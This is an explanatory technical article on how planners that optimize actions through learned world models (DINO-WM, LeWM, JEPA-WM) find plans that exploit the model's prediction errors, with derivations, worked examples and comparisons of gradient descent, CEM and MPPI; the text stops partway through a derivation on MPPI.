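# Adversarial action sequences from gradient-based planning through learned world models

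## Planning by optimizing actions inside a learned model

A world model is a neural network that learns from recorded data how an environment responds to an agent's actions. The agent can plan by running candidate action sequences through the model, comparing the predicted outcomes with a goal, and executing the sequence whose predicted outcome is closest to the goal. Engineers have long planned this way with models they derived from the laws of physics. A learned model needs no such derivation and can work directly from camera images, but it makes mistakes. Because the planner searches for the most favourable prediction, it sometimes chooses a plan that looks good only because the model's prediction is wrong, and the plan fails when the agent executes it.

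*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) applies the term "world model" to any learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics and supports understanding, prediction or decisions. Planning researchers mostly use the term more narrowly, for what Zhu calls a forward dynamics model, which predicts the consequences of an action. An inverse dynamics model instead infers the action that caused an observed change.

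### One network, two minimizations

Most of the models that matter here do not predict images. An encoder $\Phi$ turns each image $o_t$ into a vector of features, the latent state $z_t = \Phi(o_t)$, and the world model $f_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action $a_t$. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, set out the two problems that this one network has to serve:

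$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{training:}\quad & \min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\| f_\theta(z_t, a_t) - z_{t+1} \big\|_2^2 \\
\text{planning:}\quad & \min_{a_1,\dots,a_H}\; \big\| \hat z_{H+1} - z_{\text{goal}} \big\|_2^2, \qquad \hat z_1 = z_1,\quad \hat z_{t+1} = f_\theta(\hat z_t, a_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

Training optimizes the weights using states and actions from recorded trajectories, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over this data. Planning keeps the weights fixed and optimizes the actions $a_1,\dots,a_H$, which form a plan with horizon $H$. The planner applies the model $H$ times, using each predicted state as the next input. This sequence of predicted states is called a rollout. The planner searches for actions that bring the last state of the rollout as close as possible to $z_{\text{goal}}$, the encoding of an image of the desired outcome. The goal is used only in this comparison,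 so the same model can be used for any goal that can be shown in an image.

Training and planning differ in more than the variables they solve for. In training, the model's inputs are states that an agent visited and the actions it took there. In planning, the model receives its own predictions from the second step onward, along with actions that may be unlike any in the training data. Training also minimizes average error, while planning searches for the one plan with the smallest predicted distance to the goal, and a low average error guarantees little about the model's accuracy on that plan. Agrawal and colleagues argue that this mismatch explains why planning by gradient descent has performed poorly.

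### The models and tasks that recur

Most of the evidence comes from three released world models. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) trains only a predictor, on top of a frozen DINOv2 image encoder that others had already trained on a large collection of images. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), usually shortened to LeWM, trains encoder and predictor together from raw pixels. With the prediction loss alone, such an encoder could assign every image the same vector and make prediction trivially perfect, a failure known as collapse. LeWM therefore adds a second loss term that pushes the latent states toward a Gaussian distribution. JEPA-WM, from *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* (Terver, Yang and colleagues, 2025), has the same frozen encoder as DINO-WM but a different predictor, which also takes in the actions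 differently. JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture, a network that predicts features instead of pixels. In most of the experiments, one model step spans a block of five actions in the environment, so a plan of 25 actions takes five model steps.

The tasks are all simulated, and the agent usually receives its goal as an image:

- **Push-T**: a pusher slides a T-shaped block across a table until block and pusher both match a target position.
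- **PointMaze**: the agent applies forces to a ball, which has inertia, to bring it to a target in a maze.
- **Wall**: the agent has to get from one room to another through a door in the dividing wall.
- **TwoRoom**: a similar two-room problem, which recurs in the experiments with LeWM.
- **Cube**: a robot arm moves a cube to a target position.
- **Reacher**: an arm with two joints reaches for a target in a plane. In the version of Zhou and colleagues the whole arm must match a target pose.

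### How planners search

Gradient-based planning exploits the fact that a neural network is differentiable. The planner starts from random actions, computes the rollout and its distance to the goal, backpropagates that distance through every step of the rollout to the actions, and shifts each action slightly downhill:

$$a_t \leftarrow a_t - \eta\,\frac{\partial}{\partial a_t}\big\|\hat z_{H+1} - z_{\text{goal}}\big\|_2^2$$

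Here $\eta$ is a step size, and the planner repeats the update 100 times in the main experiments of Agrawal and colleagues. Sampling-based planners only run the model forward. The cross-entropy method (CEM) draws many random plans, keeps those that score best on the planning objective, refits its sampling distribution to them and repeats. Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) averages the sampled plans, giving exponentially larger weights to those that score better.

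Zhou and colleagues used both gradient descent and CEM to plan with the same DINO-WM models, executing each plan in full without correction. CEM solved 80% of the PointMaze problems and 86% of the Push-T problems, while gradient descent solved 22% and 28%. Both planners minimized the same quantity in the same network, so the difference must come from the plans they found. Gradient descent may have stalled at plans that the model predicted would fail, or it may have found plans that the model wrongly predicted would succeed. Success rates alone cannot separate these two explanations.

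Agents seldom execute a whole plan without feedback. With replanning, also called model predictive control (MPC), the agent optimizes $H$ steps, executes only the first $K$, observes the result and plans again. Maes and colleagues use it because prediction errors accumulate along a rollout, and a fresh observation resets them. Replanning raised the success rate of CEM on DINO-WM from 80% to 98% on PointMaze and from 74% to 96% on Wall.

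Replanning makes it harder to judge the model, because a bad plan runs for only a few steps before the next one replaces it. Vesessook and Yang also point out in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* that the planner is scored at step $H$, which the controller never directly executes. When they scored LeWM-style models at the end of the executed portion instead, performance recovered on Push-T and TwoRoom. Some failures blamed on the model apparently come from scoring the plan at the wrong step.

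### Predicted cost, true cost and the gap between them

The quantity that the planner minimizes is the plan's predicted cost, $\hat c = \|\hat z_{H+1} - z_{\text{goal}}\|_2^2$. If someone executes the plan, the environment ends in some real state, and the encoder can turn an image of that state into features. The true cost $c$ is the squared distance from those features to $z_{\text{goal}}$. Agrawal and colleagues call the difference the model-simulator gap:

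$$\Delta = c - \hat c$$

A large positive $\Delta$ means that the plan performs much worse when executed than the model predicts. Computing $\Delta$ requires executing the plan, in the world or in a simulator, so it is a tool for researchers and is not available to the planner.

Errors in the learned model can mislead a planner. Suppose the latent state is a single number, the position along a corridor, with the agent at 0 and the goal at 10. A run succeeds if it ends within 1 of the goal. A wall blocks the corridor at 6, and a side door leads around it. Plan A goes straight ahead in steps longer than any in the training data. Because the model was never trained on such steps hitting a wall, it predicts that the agent passes through. Plan B uses the side door.

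| Plan | Predicted end | Predicted cost | Real end | True cost | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (straight ahead) | 9.9 | 0.01 | 6.0 | 16.00 | 15.99 |
| B (through the door) | 9.0 | 1.00 | 9.2 | 0.64 | −0.36 |

The planner picks A because its predicted cost is a hundred times lower than B's, and the agent ends up against the wall. The model's prediction for B was slightly pessimistic but close to correct.

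Agrawal and colleagues used DINO-WM to measure the gap between predicted and true cost on 50 unseen PointMaze trajectories. Gradient descent lowered the predicted cost well but not the true cost, so the gap widened during optimization. CEM showed practically no gap. For PointMaze, at least, this shows that gradient descent found plans that the model mistakenly rated highly, which the success rates had not settled.

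Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, call a plan *adversarial* if it succeeds in the model's prediction but fails when the agent carries it out, and *genuine* if it works when carried out. The term *adversarial* comes from image classification. They optimized a mosaic of coloured blocks until a classifier labelled it a tabby cat with probability 0.99, though it shows no cat. In planning, the actions correspond to the image, the goal to the class, and the predicted cost to the classifier's score. In one of their examples, DINO-WM on the Wall task predicts that the agent reaches its goal, but the executed plan leaves it on the wrong side of the wall.

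Distances between feature vectors have no natural unit, so the predicted cost that counts as reaching the goal is partly a matter of convention. Tian and colleagues avoid choosing a threshold by comparing plans on problems that the planner solved earlier in its search but later failed. They could compare the two plans on 61 such problems on Wall and 21 on Cube, and in every case the failed plan had the lower predicted cost.

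### Three ways for a plan to fail

Plenty of failed plans have nothing adversarial about them. The two costs, together with the task's own test of success, sort the failures into kinds:

| Failure | Predicted cost | True cost | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search failure: no plan found that is good even in the model | high | high | small |
| Feature mismatch: the plan reaches the goal's features but not the task's goal | low | low | small |
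| Model exploitation: the model wrongly predicts success | low | high | large, positive |

Search failure is the easiest to explain. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, Zhang and Li (2026) ran JEPA-WM on Push-T with a small CEM search (5 rounds of 64 sampled plans) and with the larger search used in the released evaluation (30 rounds of 300). A single plan, executed without replanning, succeeded in 12.5% of episodes after the small search and 67.4% after the large one. Both runs used the same model and predicted cost, so the extra successes came from searching more.

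A bigger search does not help when the latent state hardly changes with the action, because all plans then have nearly the same cost and the planner has little basis for choosing between them. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) reports a LeWM model whose latent state was almost insensitive to actions, which left CEM with a flat cost surface. Success rose by 29 percentage points when the encoder was also trained so that a small network could infer the action from the latent states.

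Feature mismatch is a fault of the encoder. The planner chooses actions using distances between feature vectors, but training a world model to predict one step ahead doesn't make those distances match what the task requires. In *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (2026), a planner had to avoid tipping a cup, but the encoder mixed tipped cups with upright ones in its feature space. With the goal forty steps away, planning failed in 38% to 52% of trials, depending on which of three standard anti-collapse mechanisms the model used. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) describes a related fault, "physical representation laziness", in which the regularizer prevents collapse but the encoder still leaves out physical variables that planning needs. An executed plan can then bring the true cost close to zero and still leave the cup on its side.

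Taken literally, the definition of an adversarial plan also covers this case, because the model predicts success and the execution fails. But when the gap $\Delta$ is near zero, the model predicted the resulting features correctly and the failure came from the encoder's distance, so a more accurate predictor would not help. The optimizer has exploited an error in the model's prediction only when $\Delta$ is large.

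Zhang and Li measured how much the predictor and the feature distance each contribute to misranking plans. In each of 144 episodes per task, they executed 64 plans from the last round of a small CEM search, then ranked them once by predicted cost and once by true cost. They scored each ranking by its regret, which is how much farther from success the top-ranked plan ended than the best plan available, scaled so that 0 means always picking the best plan and 1 means doing no better than a random pick. For JEPA-WM on PointMaze, the predicted cost had a regret of 0.61 and the true cost 0.06, so nearly all the misranking came from the predictor. On Push-T the figures were 0.58 and 0.53, so even a perfect predictor would hardly have improved the choice, because the feature distance ordered the plans badly. Wall lay in between, at 0.38 and 0.25. DINO-WM showed the same pattern on all three tasks.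 Misranking by the predictor gives a planner errors to exploit but doesn't prove that it has exploited them, and the amount of this misranking evidently varies widely across tasks.

Adversarial plans also differ from adversarial attacks, in which an outsider intends harm. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who knows the model's weights and can change each pixel of the agent's input images by a small amount, but cannot alter the environment. In its "state hallucination" attack, the attacker adjusts the current image until the encoder maps it close to the latent state of a different situation, so the planner starts from the wrong state. An adversarial plan can arise from an accurate, unaltered image because the planner itself optimizes the actions and, unless someone limits it, can move them far from the recorded data whenever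 that lowers the predicted cost. The paper concludes that the main defence against its attacks is a robust encoder, which by itself does not correct a predictor that misjudges the planner's actions.

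## Why gradient descent on the actions finds the model's errors

Gradient-based planning depends on how the model's prediction changes when an action changes slightly. Training doesn't directly check whether these changes are accurate. The planner uses them to update the actions by gradient descent for a hundred iterations or more, which tends to lead it towards plans whose predicted outcomes are better than their real ones.

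### One iteration

Each iteration consists of a rollout, a comparison with the goal, a backward pass and an update of the actions. Only the backward pass uses the model's derivatives. It runs through the stored rollout in reverse and computes how much a small change in each action would change the predicted cost.

The backward pass needs two derivatives of the model at every step. The state Jacobian $A_t$ is a matrix that records how each feature of the next predicted state responds to each feature of the current one. The action Jacobian $B_t$ records how the next state responds to each component of the action:

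$$A_t = \frac{\partial f_\theta}{\partial z}(\hat z_t, a_t), \qquad B_t = \frac{\partial f_\theta}{\partial a}(\hat z_t, a_t)$$

Let $g_t$ be the sensitivity of the predicted cost to the predicted state $\hat z_t$. The backward pass computes it from the end of the plan to the beginning:

$$g_{H+1} = 2\,(\hat z_{H+1} - z_{\text{goal}}), \qquad g_t = A_t^\top g_{t+1}, \qquad \frac{\partial \hat c}{\partial a_t} = B_t^\top g_{t+1}$$

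Written out in full, the gradient for action $a_t$ is a product of one action Jacobian, all the later state Jacobians and the remaining distance to the goal:

$$\frac{\partial \hat c}{\partial a_t} = B_t^\top A_{t+1}^\top A_{t+2}^\top \cdots A_H^\top \; 2\,(\hat z_{H+1} - z_{\text{goal}})$$

In a 50-step plan, the first action's gradient contains 49 state Jacobians, while the last action's contains none. Agrawal and colleagues also include the intermediate states' distances from the goal in the planning objective, and each distance adds a shorter product of the same form to the gradient.

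Suppose that an agent's state is a single number, its position, and that it has to get from 0 to 10 in two steps. Each unit of action moves it 2 units, but the learned model predicts 1, so $f_\theta(z,a) = z + a$. The model's state Jacobian of 1 is correct, but its action Jacobian is also 1 and should be 2. The plan starts with both actions at 1, and the step size is 0.1. The rollout passes through 0, 1 and 2, so the predicted cost is $(2-10)^2 = 64$. The gradient for both actions is $2(2-10) = -16$, and the update raises both to 2.6.

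| Updates | Each action | Predicted end | Predicted cost | Real end | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 64.00 | 4.00 | 36.00 |
| 1 | 2.60 | 5.20 | 23.04 | 10.40 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 3.56 | 7.12 | 8.29 | 14.24 | 17.98 |
| 3 | 4.14 | 8.27 | 2.99 | 16.54 | 42.82 |
| many | 5.00 | 10.00 | 0.00 | 20.00 | 100.00 |

After one update, the plan would take the agent almost exactly to the goal in reality. But the model predicts a position of 5.2, so the planner keeps enlarging the actions until the predicted cost reaches zero and the agent overshoots the goal by 10 units. Backpropagation correctly computes the derivative of the predicted cost, −16. The overshoot happens because the true cost has a different derivative, which has the opposite sign from the first update onward.

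The Jacobians' errors compound over longer plans. If a model's state were a single number and its state Jacobian were 5% too large at every step, the product of 49 of them would overstate the first action's influence about elevenfold. *Model-Augmented Actor-Critic* (2020) measures gradient error on a double integrator, a system whose input sets its acceleration and whose exact gradient is known. It uses the gradient to train a policy, a network that chooses actions, and a learned value function estimates the reward after the horizon. As the horizon grew, the gradient error first fell, because the value function's error counted for less, and then rose as the errors of the learned dynamics accumulated. Separately, long products of Jacobians can explode or vanish even when the model is perfect.

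### What the training loss leaves open

The training loss compares the model's outputs with recorded next states and has no term for the slope of the output between the recorded points. Two models with nearly the same outputs can have very different slopes. Adding the ripple $0.01 \sin(100\,a)$ to an exact prediction changes it by at most 0.01 and so raises the squared error by at most 0.0001, but the ripple's slope ranges from −1 to 1. If the true slope is 0.5, the model's slope then ranges from −0.5 to 1.5, and the planner would move the wrong way at actions where it is negative.

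*Gradient Information Matters in Policy Optimization by Back-propagating through Model* raises this objection for policies trained with gradients from a learned model. Model learning ignores the error of the gradient, so the gradient is not guaranteed to be accurate. Agrawal and colleagues make the same point about planning, where a next-state loss does not specifically train a world model to have well-behaved gradients with respect to its inputs.

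Recorded behaviour also leaves some directions almost untried. Expert demonstrations are repetitive, because someone who pushes an object competently holds the tool at much the same angle every time. Let $v$ be a direction of unit length in the space of actions, and suppose that every recorded action has the same component $b$ along it, so $v^\top a = b$. Take any vector $u$ in the latent space and change the model to

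$$f'_\theta(z,a) = f_\theta(z,a) + u\,(v^\top a - b)$$

The added term is zero on every recorded example, so it leaves the training loss unchanged, but it changes the action Jacobian by $u v^\top$. In the backward pass, the gradient for $a_t$ changes by $v\,(u^\top g_{t+1})$. This change lies along $v$, the one direction about which the recordings contain no information, so the data determine neither its size nor its sign. The network's $u$ depends on its initial weights, its architecture and the course of training.

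Real recordings usually vary a little in every direction, which constrains $u$ only weakly. If the recorded actions spread along $v$ with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the model is otherwise exact, a spurious term with $\|u\| = 1$ adds 0.0001 to the average squared error. When a planner moves the action one unit along $v$, the prediction has a squared error of 1.

Held-out validation data doesn't reveal this. It comes from the same source as the training data and lacks the same variation, so a spurious slope adds as little to the error there as in training. Pham and Bera (2026), in *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models*, give an example from Push-T of how far a search can stray from recorded behaviour. CEM lowered the predicted cost from 4.75, the value for the expert's own actions, to 4.40. Meanwhile, the plan moved away from the expert's actions, and its largest action grew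 to 2.32 times the expert's largest. They don't report the outcome of executing that plan, so it may or may not have failed.

Tian and colleagues traced the failures on the Wall task to an inconsistency in the released recordings. The agent moves two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the stored positions. DINO-WM learned both rates. Its validation loss looked normal, but it underestimated by half how far an action moves the position, which is the error in the two-step example above. The planner, CEM in this case, exploited this error by choosing actions that were too large. Of the problems solved by the plan from at least one iteration, the final plan failed 52%, a share that Tian and colleagues call the adversarial rate. Further training on corrected positions cut this rate to 5% and raised success from 39% to 82%. The same further training on the original positions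 reached only 42% success on a sample of 50 problems, so the improvement came from the correction rather than the extra training.

Their TwoRoom result is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. They recomputed the averages that LeWM uses to normalize its internal signals, and the validation loss fell from 0.066 to 0.012, while the adversarial rate rose from 7% to 10%. That rise may well be chance, but the adversarial rate did not improve despite the much lower validation loss.

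Gradient descent is also handicapped because, from the second step on, the planner evaluates the Jacobians at states the model itself predicted. Agrawal and colleagues offer two hypotheses for why gradient descent in particular produces a gap between predicted and true cost. One is that small, smooth steps along the gradient easily lead to latent states outside the training data. The other is that the predicted cost is a rough function of the actions, with poor local minima where the gap can be large.

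To test whether missing data was the cause, they ran the planner on recorded start and goal states, used the simulator to find where its plans actually led, and trained the model further on the results. The gap on PointMaze did not shrink. They infer that data coverage is not necessarily the underlying cause, and turn to the smoothness of the cost instead. That inference goes slightly beyond what the experiment shows. The planner may find new errors in the retrained model as fast as the extra training removes old ones, in which case coverage would matter but would take far more data to achieve.

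### Selecting for favourable errors

An error in the model would do little harm if it affected all plans alike. Write the predicted cost of a plan $a = (a_1,\dots,a_H)$ as the true cost plus the model's error:

$$\hat c(a) = c(a) + e(a)$$

The error $e$ is the model-simulator gap with its sign reversed, $e = -\Delta$, so a negative error means that the model underestimates the plan's cost. A planner that minimizes the sum $\hat c$ can lower it by finding a plan that ends nearer the goal or one with a more negative error, and it cannot distinguish the two because it computes only $\hat c$. Only differences in error between plans can mislead the search, because an error that was the same for every plan, however large, would not change their ranking.

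One can also bound the damage. Let $a^*$ be the plan with the lowest predicted cost and $a^\circ$ the plan with the lowest true cost. Since $\hat c(a^*) \le \hat c(a^\circ)$, it follows that

$$c(a^*) - c(a^\circ) \;\le\; e(a^\circ) - e(a^*)$$

The chosen plan can be worse than the best plan by at most the amount by which the model overestimates the chosen plan more than the best one. If the model's error in scoring any plan the search can reach is at most $E$ in size, the chosen plan is at most $2E$ worse than the best. Validation loss doesn't supply such an $E$, because it is an average over recorded transitions and the bound needs the worst case over all reachable plans.

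For gradient descent, the effect shows up in each update. The planner moves the plan by $-\eta(\nabla c + \nabla e)$, where $\nabla$ stands for the derivatives with respect to all actions. For a small step, the two parts of the predicted cost change by

$$\delta c \approx -\eta\,\big(\|\nabla c\|^2 + \nabla c \cdot \nabla e\big), \qquad \delta e \approx -\eta\,\big(\|\nabla e\|^2 + \nabla c \cdot \nabla e\big)$$

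Early in a search the plan is usually far from the goal and $\nabla c$ is large, so the true cost falls. Near a good plan $\nabla c$ shrinks towards zero, while $\nabla e$ generally does not. The updates then mostly make the error more negative, and they raise the true cost whenever the two gradients are sufficiently opposed. The search stops where $\nabla c = -\nabla e$, because there any small change to the plan that lowers the true cost raises the error by the same amount. The true cost in the small table above follows this pattern, falling to 0.16 and then climbing to 100.

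In *The Optimizer's Curse*, a paper on decision analysis, Smith and Winkler (2006) proved that when an analyst estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, its true value will on average fall short of that estimate, even if each estimate is unbiased. This happens because picking the highest estimate favours options whose value was overestimated. Suppose several plans have the same true cost, and the model's errors in predicting it are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The lowest predicted cost will then be, on average, about 0.85 below the true cost with three plans, 2.0 below with 30 and 2.9 below with 300.

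Smith and Winkler propose correcting each estimate with Bayesian methods before choosing, which in effect discounts less certain estimates. This requires some knowledge of how uncertain each estimate is, but the world models considered here output a single predicted state with no measure of confidence.

Tian and colleagues observed this kind of selection directly. With DINO-WM on Wall, they executed 50 candidate plans from one iteration of CEM and compared the predicted costs with the true ones. At iteration 10, on average 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates was also present in their true costs. By iteration 20 this had dropped to 44%, so more than half of the predicted difference was model error. CEM doesn't use derivatives, so the selection argument holds for any method that searches hard enough for low predicted cost. Gradient descent also uses the model's derivatives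 to choose the direction in which to change the actions.

### Why many coordinates make it worse

The argument that direction matters comes from image classification. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that ordinary linear behaviour is enough to explain why a change too small to see can reverse a classifier's decision. Researchers had previously attributed this to the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. In a linear model whose weight vector $w$ has $n$ components of average absolute value $m$, changing each input component by at most $\varepsilon$ can increase the output by up to $\varepsilon m n$. This largest increase comes from moving each component by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of the sign of its weight. For fixed $\varepsilon$ and $m$, it grows with the number of components.

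The simplest demonstration in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" used logistic regression, which is linear up to its final step, to distinguish handwritten threes from sevens. Shifting every pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction that made the correct label less likely raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

In planning, the input is the plan, which has one coordinate per action dimension per time step. A plan with 50 steps and 2 action dimensions has 100 coordinates. Suppose the true cost is flat around the current plan and the model's error has a slope of 0.05 in every coordinate, with a random sign. Moving one coordinate by 0.1 changes the error by only 0.005. If the planner moves every coordinate by 0.1 against its slope, the changes add up to 0.5, so the predicted cost falls by 0.5 and the true cost does not change.

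A random move of the same size, with a coin toss deciding the direction of each coordinate, mostly cancels itself out. Its effect is zero on average, with a standard deviation of $0.005 \times \sqrt{100} = 0.05$. A planner that tries 300 random moves and keeps the best one gains about 2.9 standard deviations, or 0.14. (300 is the number of plans that CEM samples per iteration in the released DINO-WM and LeWM planners.) The following figures repeat the calculation for shorter and longer plans:

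| Coordinates in the plan | Move against the slope | Typical random move | Best of 300 random moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 5.00 | 0.16 | 0.45 |

300 random tries find most of the available error when there are 10 coordinates, but only about a tenth of it when there are 1,000. The advantage of knowing the gradient grows with the square root of the number of coordinates, as long as the slopes are about equal in size. The advantage is smaller if the error depends on only a few coordinates.

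Goodfellow and colleagues also tested random noise as a defence. A network for handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of their adversarial images after ordinary training, and a control network trained on images with every pixel moved up or down at random still misclassified 86.2%. Zero-mean noise has an expected dot product of zero with any fixed direction, so it seldom moves an image far in the direction that causes errors.

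The planner's optimizer often takes the kind of step that Goodfellow and colleagues describe. Adam, which Agrawal and colleagues use for gradient-based planning, divides each coordinate's gradient by a running estimate of its size. On the first update the gradient's size and the estimate are practically equal, so every coordinate moves by the full step size in a direction set by the gradient's sign, however small the gradient is. Planning also lacks the limit $\varepsilon$. An attacker has to keep a change small for it to stay invisible, but the planner can change the actions as much as the step size and the number of iterations allow.

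The example assumes that the error is linear over the whole move, which isn't true of real networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined piecewise-linear classifiers and found that an image and its adversarial version lie on different linear pieces. It also found that the networks were markedly less linear along the gradient-sign direction than along random ones, which contradicts the assumption behind the linear explanation. The 0.5 therefore illustrates how small slopes add up, and the real figure could be much lower or higher. Nonlinearity is less of a problem for a planner than for a one-step attack, because the planner recomputes the gradient after every small update and needs the linear approximation to hold only over that update. The example also assumes that the true cost is flat, and this assumption matters more. Wherever the true cost slopes more steeply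 than the error, gradient descent moves the plan in a useful direction.

### The reactor experiment

*Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (Boney, Di Palo and colleagues, 2019) described planning as an adversarial attack by the agent on its own model. Henaff, Whitney and LeCun had reported this exploitation of model errors in 2017, but Boney and colleagues gave an unusually stark example, with a lot of data and a long search.

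Their environment was a simulation of a chemical reactor that engineers had used as a control benchmark since 1993. A single vessel receives two feeds, one containing substances A, B and C and the other pure A. A and C react in the vapour to form the product D, which collects as a liquid. The operator controls a valve on each feed and one on the vapour outlet, and reads ten measurements, including pressure, flow rates and composition. The task was to raise production from 100 to 130 kilomoles an hour as fast as possible without violating the plant's other constraints.

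To collect data, they let the benchmark's conventional feedback controllers steer the plant towards randomly chosen targets for about 0.5 million steps. They trained a recurrent network, which carries a memory of earlier inputs, on these recordings to predict the next measurements from the valve settings and the measurements so far. They then planned 30 hours ahead in 300 steps, which gives 900 coordinates for the three valves. Starting from the valve settings that the conventional controllers would have chosen, they ran 10,000 iterations of Adam to minimize the distance from the targets for production, pressure and the share of A in the outlet stream.

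The resulting plan moved the valves abruptly. When Boney and colleagues ran it in the simulator without feedback, the measurements differed widely from the model's prediction and the pressure rose above the permitted limit. They give this limit as 300 kPa in the main text and 3,000 kPa, the pressure at which the plant shuts down, in the appendix. Only 3,000 makes sense, because the target pressure was 2,850 kPa. When they added a penalty on plans unlike the recorded ones, the same search reached its targets in about ten hours, faster than the conventional controllers, and the plant stayed close to the prediction.

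Half a million steps is a lot of data for a system with three controls and ten measurements. But every step came from the same controllers, which set the valves according to the measurements, so the recordings probably contain few cases in which the valves moved abruptly or independently of the plant's condition. The data would then do little to constrain the model's response to such moves, as described above, although Boney and colleagues did not examine the model's derivatives. The search was also unusually long. Boney and colleagues conclude that regularization, meaning some such penalty, is necessary even in a low-dimensional environment with plentiful data. One plan for one plant is too little evidence for a general rule, and another of their experiments is evidence against it.

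### When the search finds little to exploit

That experiment used Cartpole, in which the agent swings up a pole attached to a moving cart and balances it. Cartpole has one action variable and five state variables, and a handful of episodes was enough to learn a very good model. Neither CEM nor Adam exploited the model. The plans stayed within the recorded data, and the penalty made no noticeable difference to them. In Half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with six action variables and nineteen state variables, Adam did exploit the same kind of model.

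If a model is accurate everywhere the planner can go, the planner has no errors to exploit, as the bound $2E$ implies. In a small system, the data can come close to covering everything. Sampling each input of a one-step model at ten values takes a million combinations for Cartpole's six inputs and $10^{25}$ for Half-cheetah's twenty-five. No one would collect data on such a grid, and a network can generalize between points, but coverage still quickly becomes impossible as the number of inputs grows. A longer plan doesn't add inputs, because the model predicts one step at a time, but it gives the planner more coordinates to move and so more small errors to add up.

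The Cartpole result is limited because Boney and colleagues list only ten iterations of Adam per search for Cartpole and 10,000 for the reactor, so the two experiments differ in search length as well as size. Half-cheetah also had ten iterations, which suggests that size matters in its own right.

Replanning can unintentionally lengthen the search. If the agent starts each new search from the previous solution, the iterations add up over an episode. Boney and colleagues' agent did this, and they found that it made exploitation worse. A new observation corrects the starting state but doesn't undo the changes that earlier searches made to the plan.

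Planners also found little to exploit in some of the larger latent world models. When Tian and colleagues ran CEM on DINO-WM, its final plans solved every problem it had solved at any iteration, 46 on Push-T and 50 on PointMaze. But when Agrawal and colleagues ran gradient descent on DINO-WM, it widened the gap between predicted and true cost on PointMaze. A model that works well with one planner may therefore still have errors that another planner will find.

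## How the cross-entropy method and MPPI compare

CEM and MPPI do not use the model's derivatives, so they cannot follow a spurious slope in every coordinate at once. But they still choose plans by predicted cost, so they also tend to select plans whose cost the model underestimates. How much safer they are than gradient descent depends on the shape of the model's errors and the length of the search.

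### The two algorithms

Both planners keep a normal distribution over plans and improve it step by step. The distribution has a mean plan $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma_i$ for each coordinate $i$ of the plan. One iteration of CEM goes as follows:

1. Draw $N$ plans $a^{(1)},\dots,a^{(N)}$ from $\mathcal{N}\big(\mu, \mathrm{diag}(\sigma^2)\big)$.
2. Roll out each plan in the world model and compute its predicted cost $\hat c(a^{(j)})$.
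3. Keep the set $\mathcal{E}$ of the $K$ plans with the lowest predicted cost.
4. Refit the distribution to the plans in $\mathcal{E}$:

$$\mu_i \leftarrow \frac{1}{K}\sum_{a\in\mathcal{E}} a_i, \qquad \sigma_i^2 \leftarrow \frac{1}{K}\sum_{a\in\mathcal{E}} (a_i-\mu_i)^2$$

After the last iteration, the planner returns $\mu$. The released CEM planners for DINO-WM and LeWM use $N=300$, $K=30$ and 30 iterations, or 9,000 rollouts per plan. Because $\mu$ is an average, the model may never have scored it. That seems to matter little in practice. In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran CEM on 65 Push-T problems, and the final mean had the same outcome as the best-scoring sampled plan on every one.

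MPPI draws and scores plans in the same way but gives each plan a weight that falls exponentially with its predicted cost. The new mean is the weighted average:

$$w_j = \frac{\exp\!\big(-\hat c(a^{(j)})/\lambda\big)}{\sum_{k}\exp\!\big(-\hat c(a^{(k)})/\lambda\big)}, \qquad \mu \leftarrow \sum_{j} w_j\, a^{(j)}$$

The temperature $\lambda$ sets how heavily MPPI weights plans with low predicted cost. Suppose the planner samples four values for a single action, 0, 1, 2 and 3, with predicted costs of 3, 1, 2 and 4. CEM with two survivors moves the mean to 1.5. MPPI moves it to 1.01 if $\lambda = 0.2$, because the lowest-cost plan gets nearly all the weight. It moves the mean to 1.21 if $\lambda = 1$, and to 1.45 if $\lambda = 10$, when the weights are almost equal.

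Many implementations mix CEM and MPPI. Jia and colleagues ran a version of MPPI that weights only the 64 best-scoring of 300 plans, and the version released with JEPA-WM executes a sampled plan instead of the mean. Terver and colleagues call MPPI a variant of CEM. *Skill-JEPA* (Couso Coddou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes both with one template, in which a planner samples, scores and refits, and the methods differ only in how they weight and refit. The template also covers iCEM, which correlates the random noise across time steps and reuses good plans from earlier iterations.

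### MPPI as gradient descent on a smoothed cost

Although MPPI never differentiates the model, its update is a gradient step. It descends a smoothed version of the predicted cost, blurred by the noise that the planner adds to its plans. To see this, assume for simplicity that every coordinate has the same spread $\sigma$ and define

$$F(\mu) = -\lambda \log\, \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mathcal{N}(\mu,\sigma^2 I)}\Big[e^{-\hat c(a)/\lambda}\Big]$$

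Only the normal density depends on $\mu$, and its derivative with respect to $\mu$ is the density times $(a-\mu)/\sigma^2$. Therefore

$$\nabla F(\mu) = -\frac{\lambda}{\sigma^2}\;\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\hat c(a)/\lambda}(a-\mu)\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\hat c(a)/\lambda}\big]}$$

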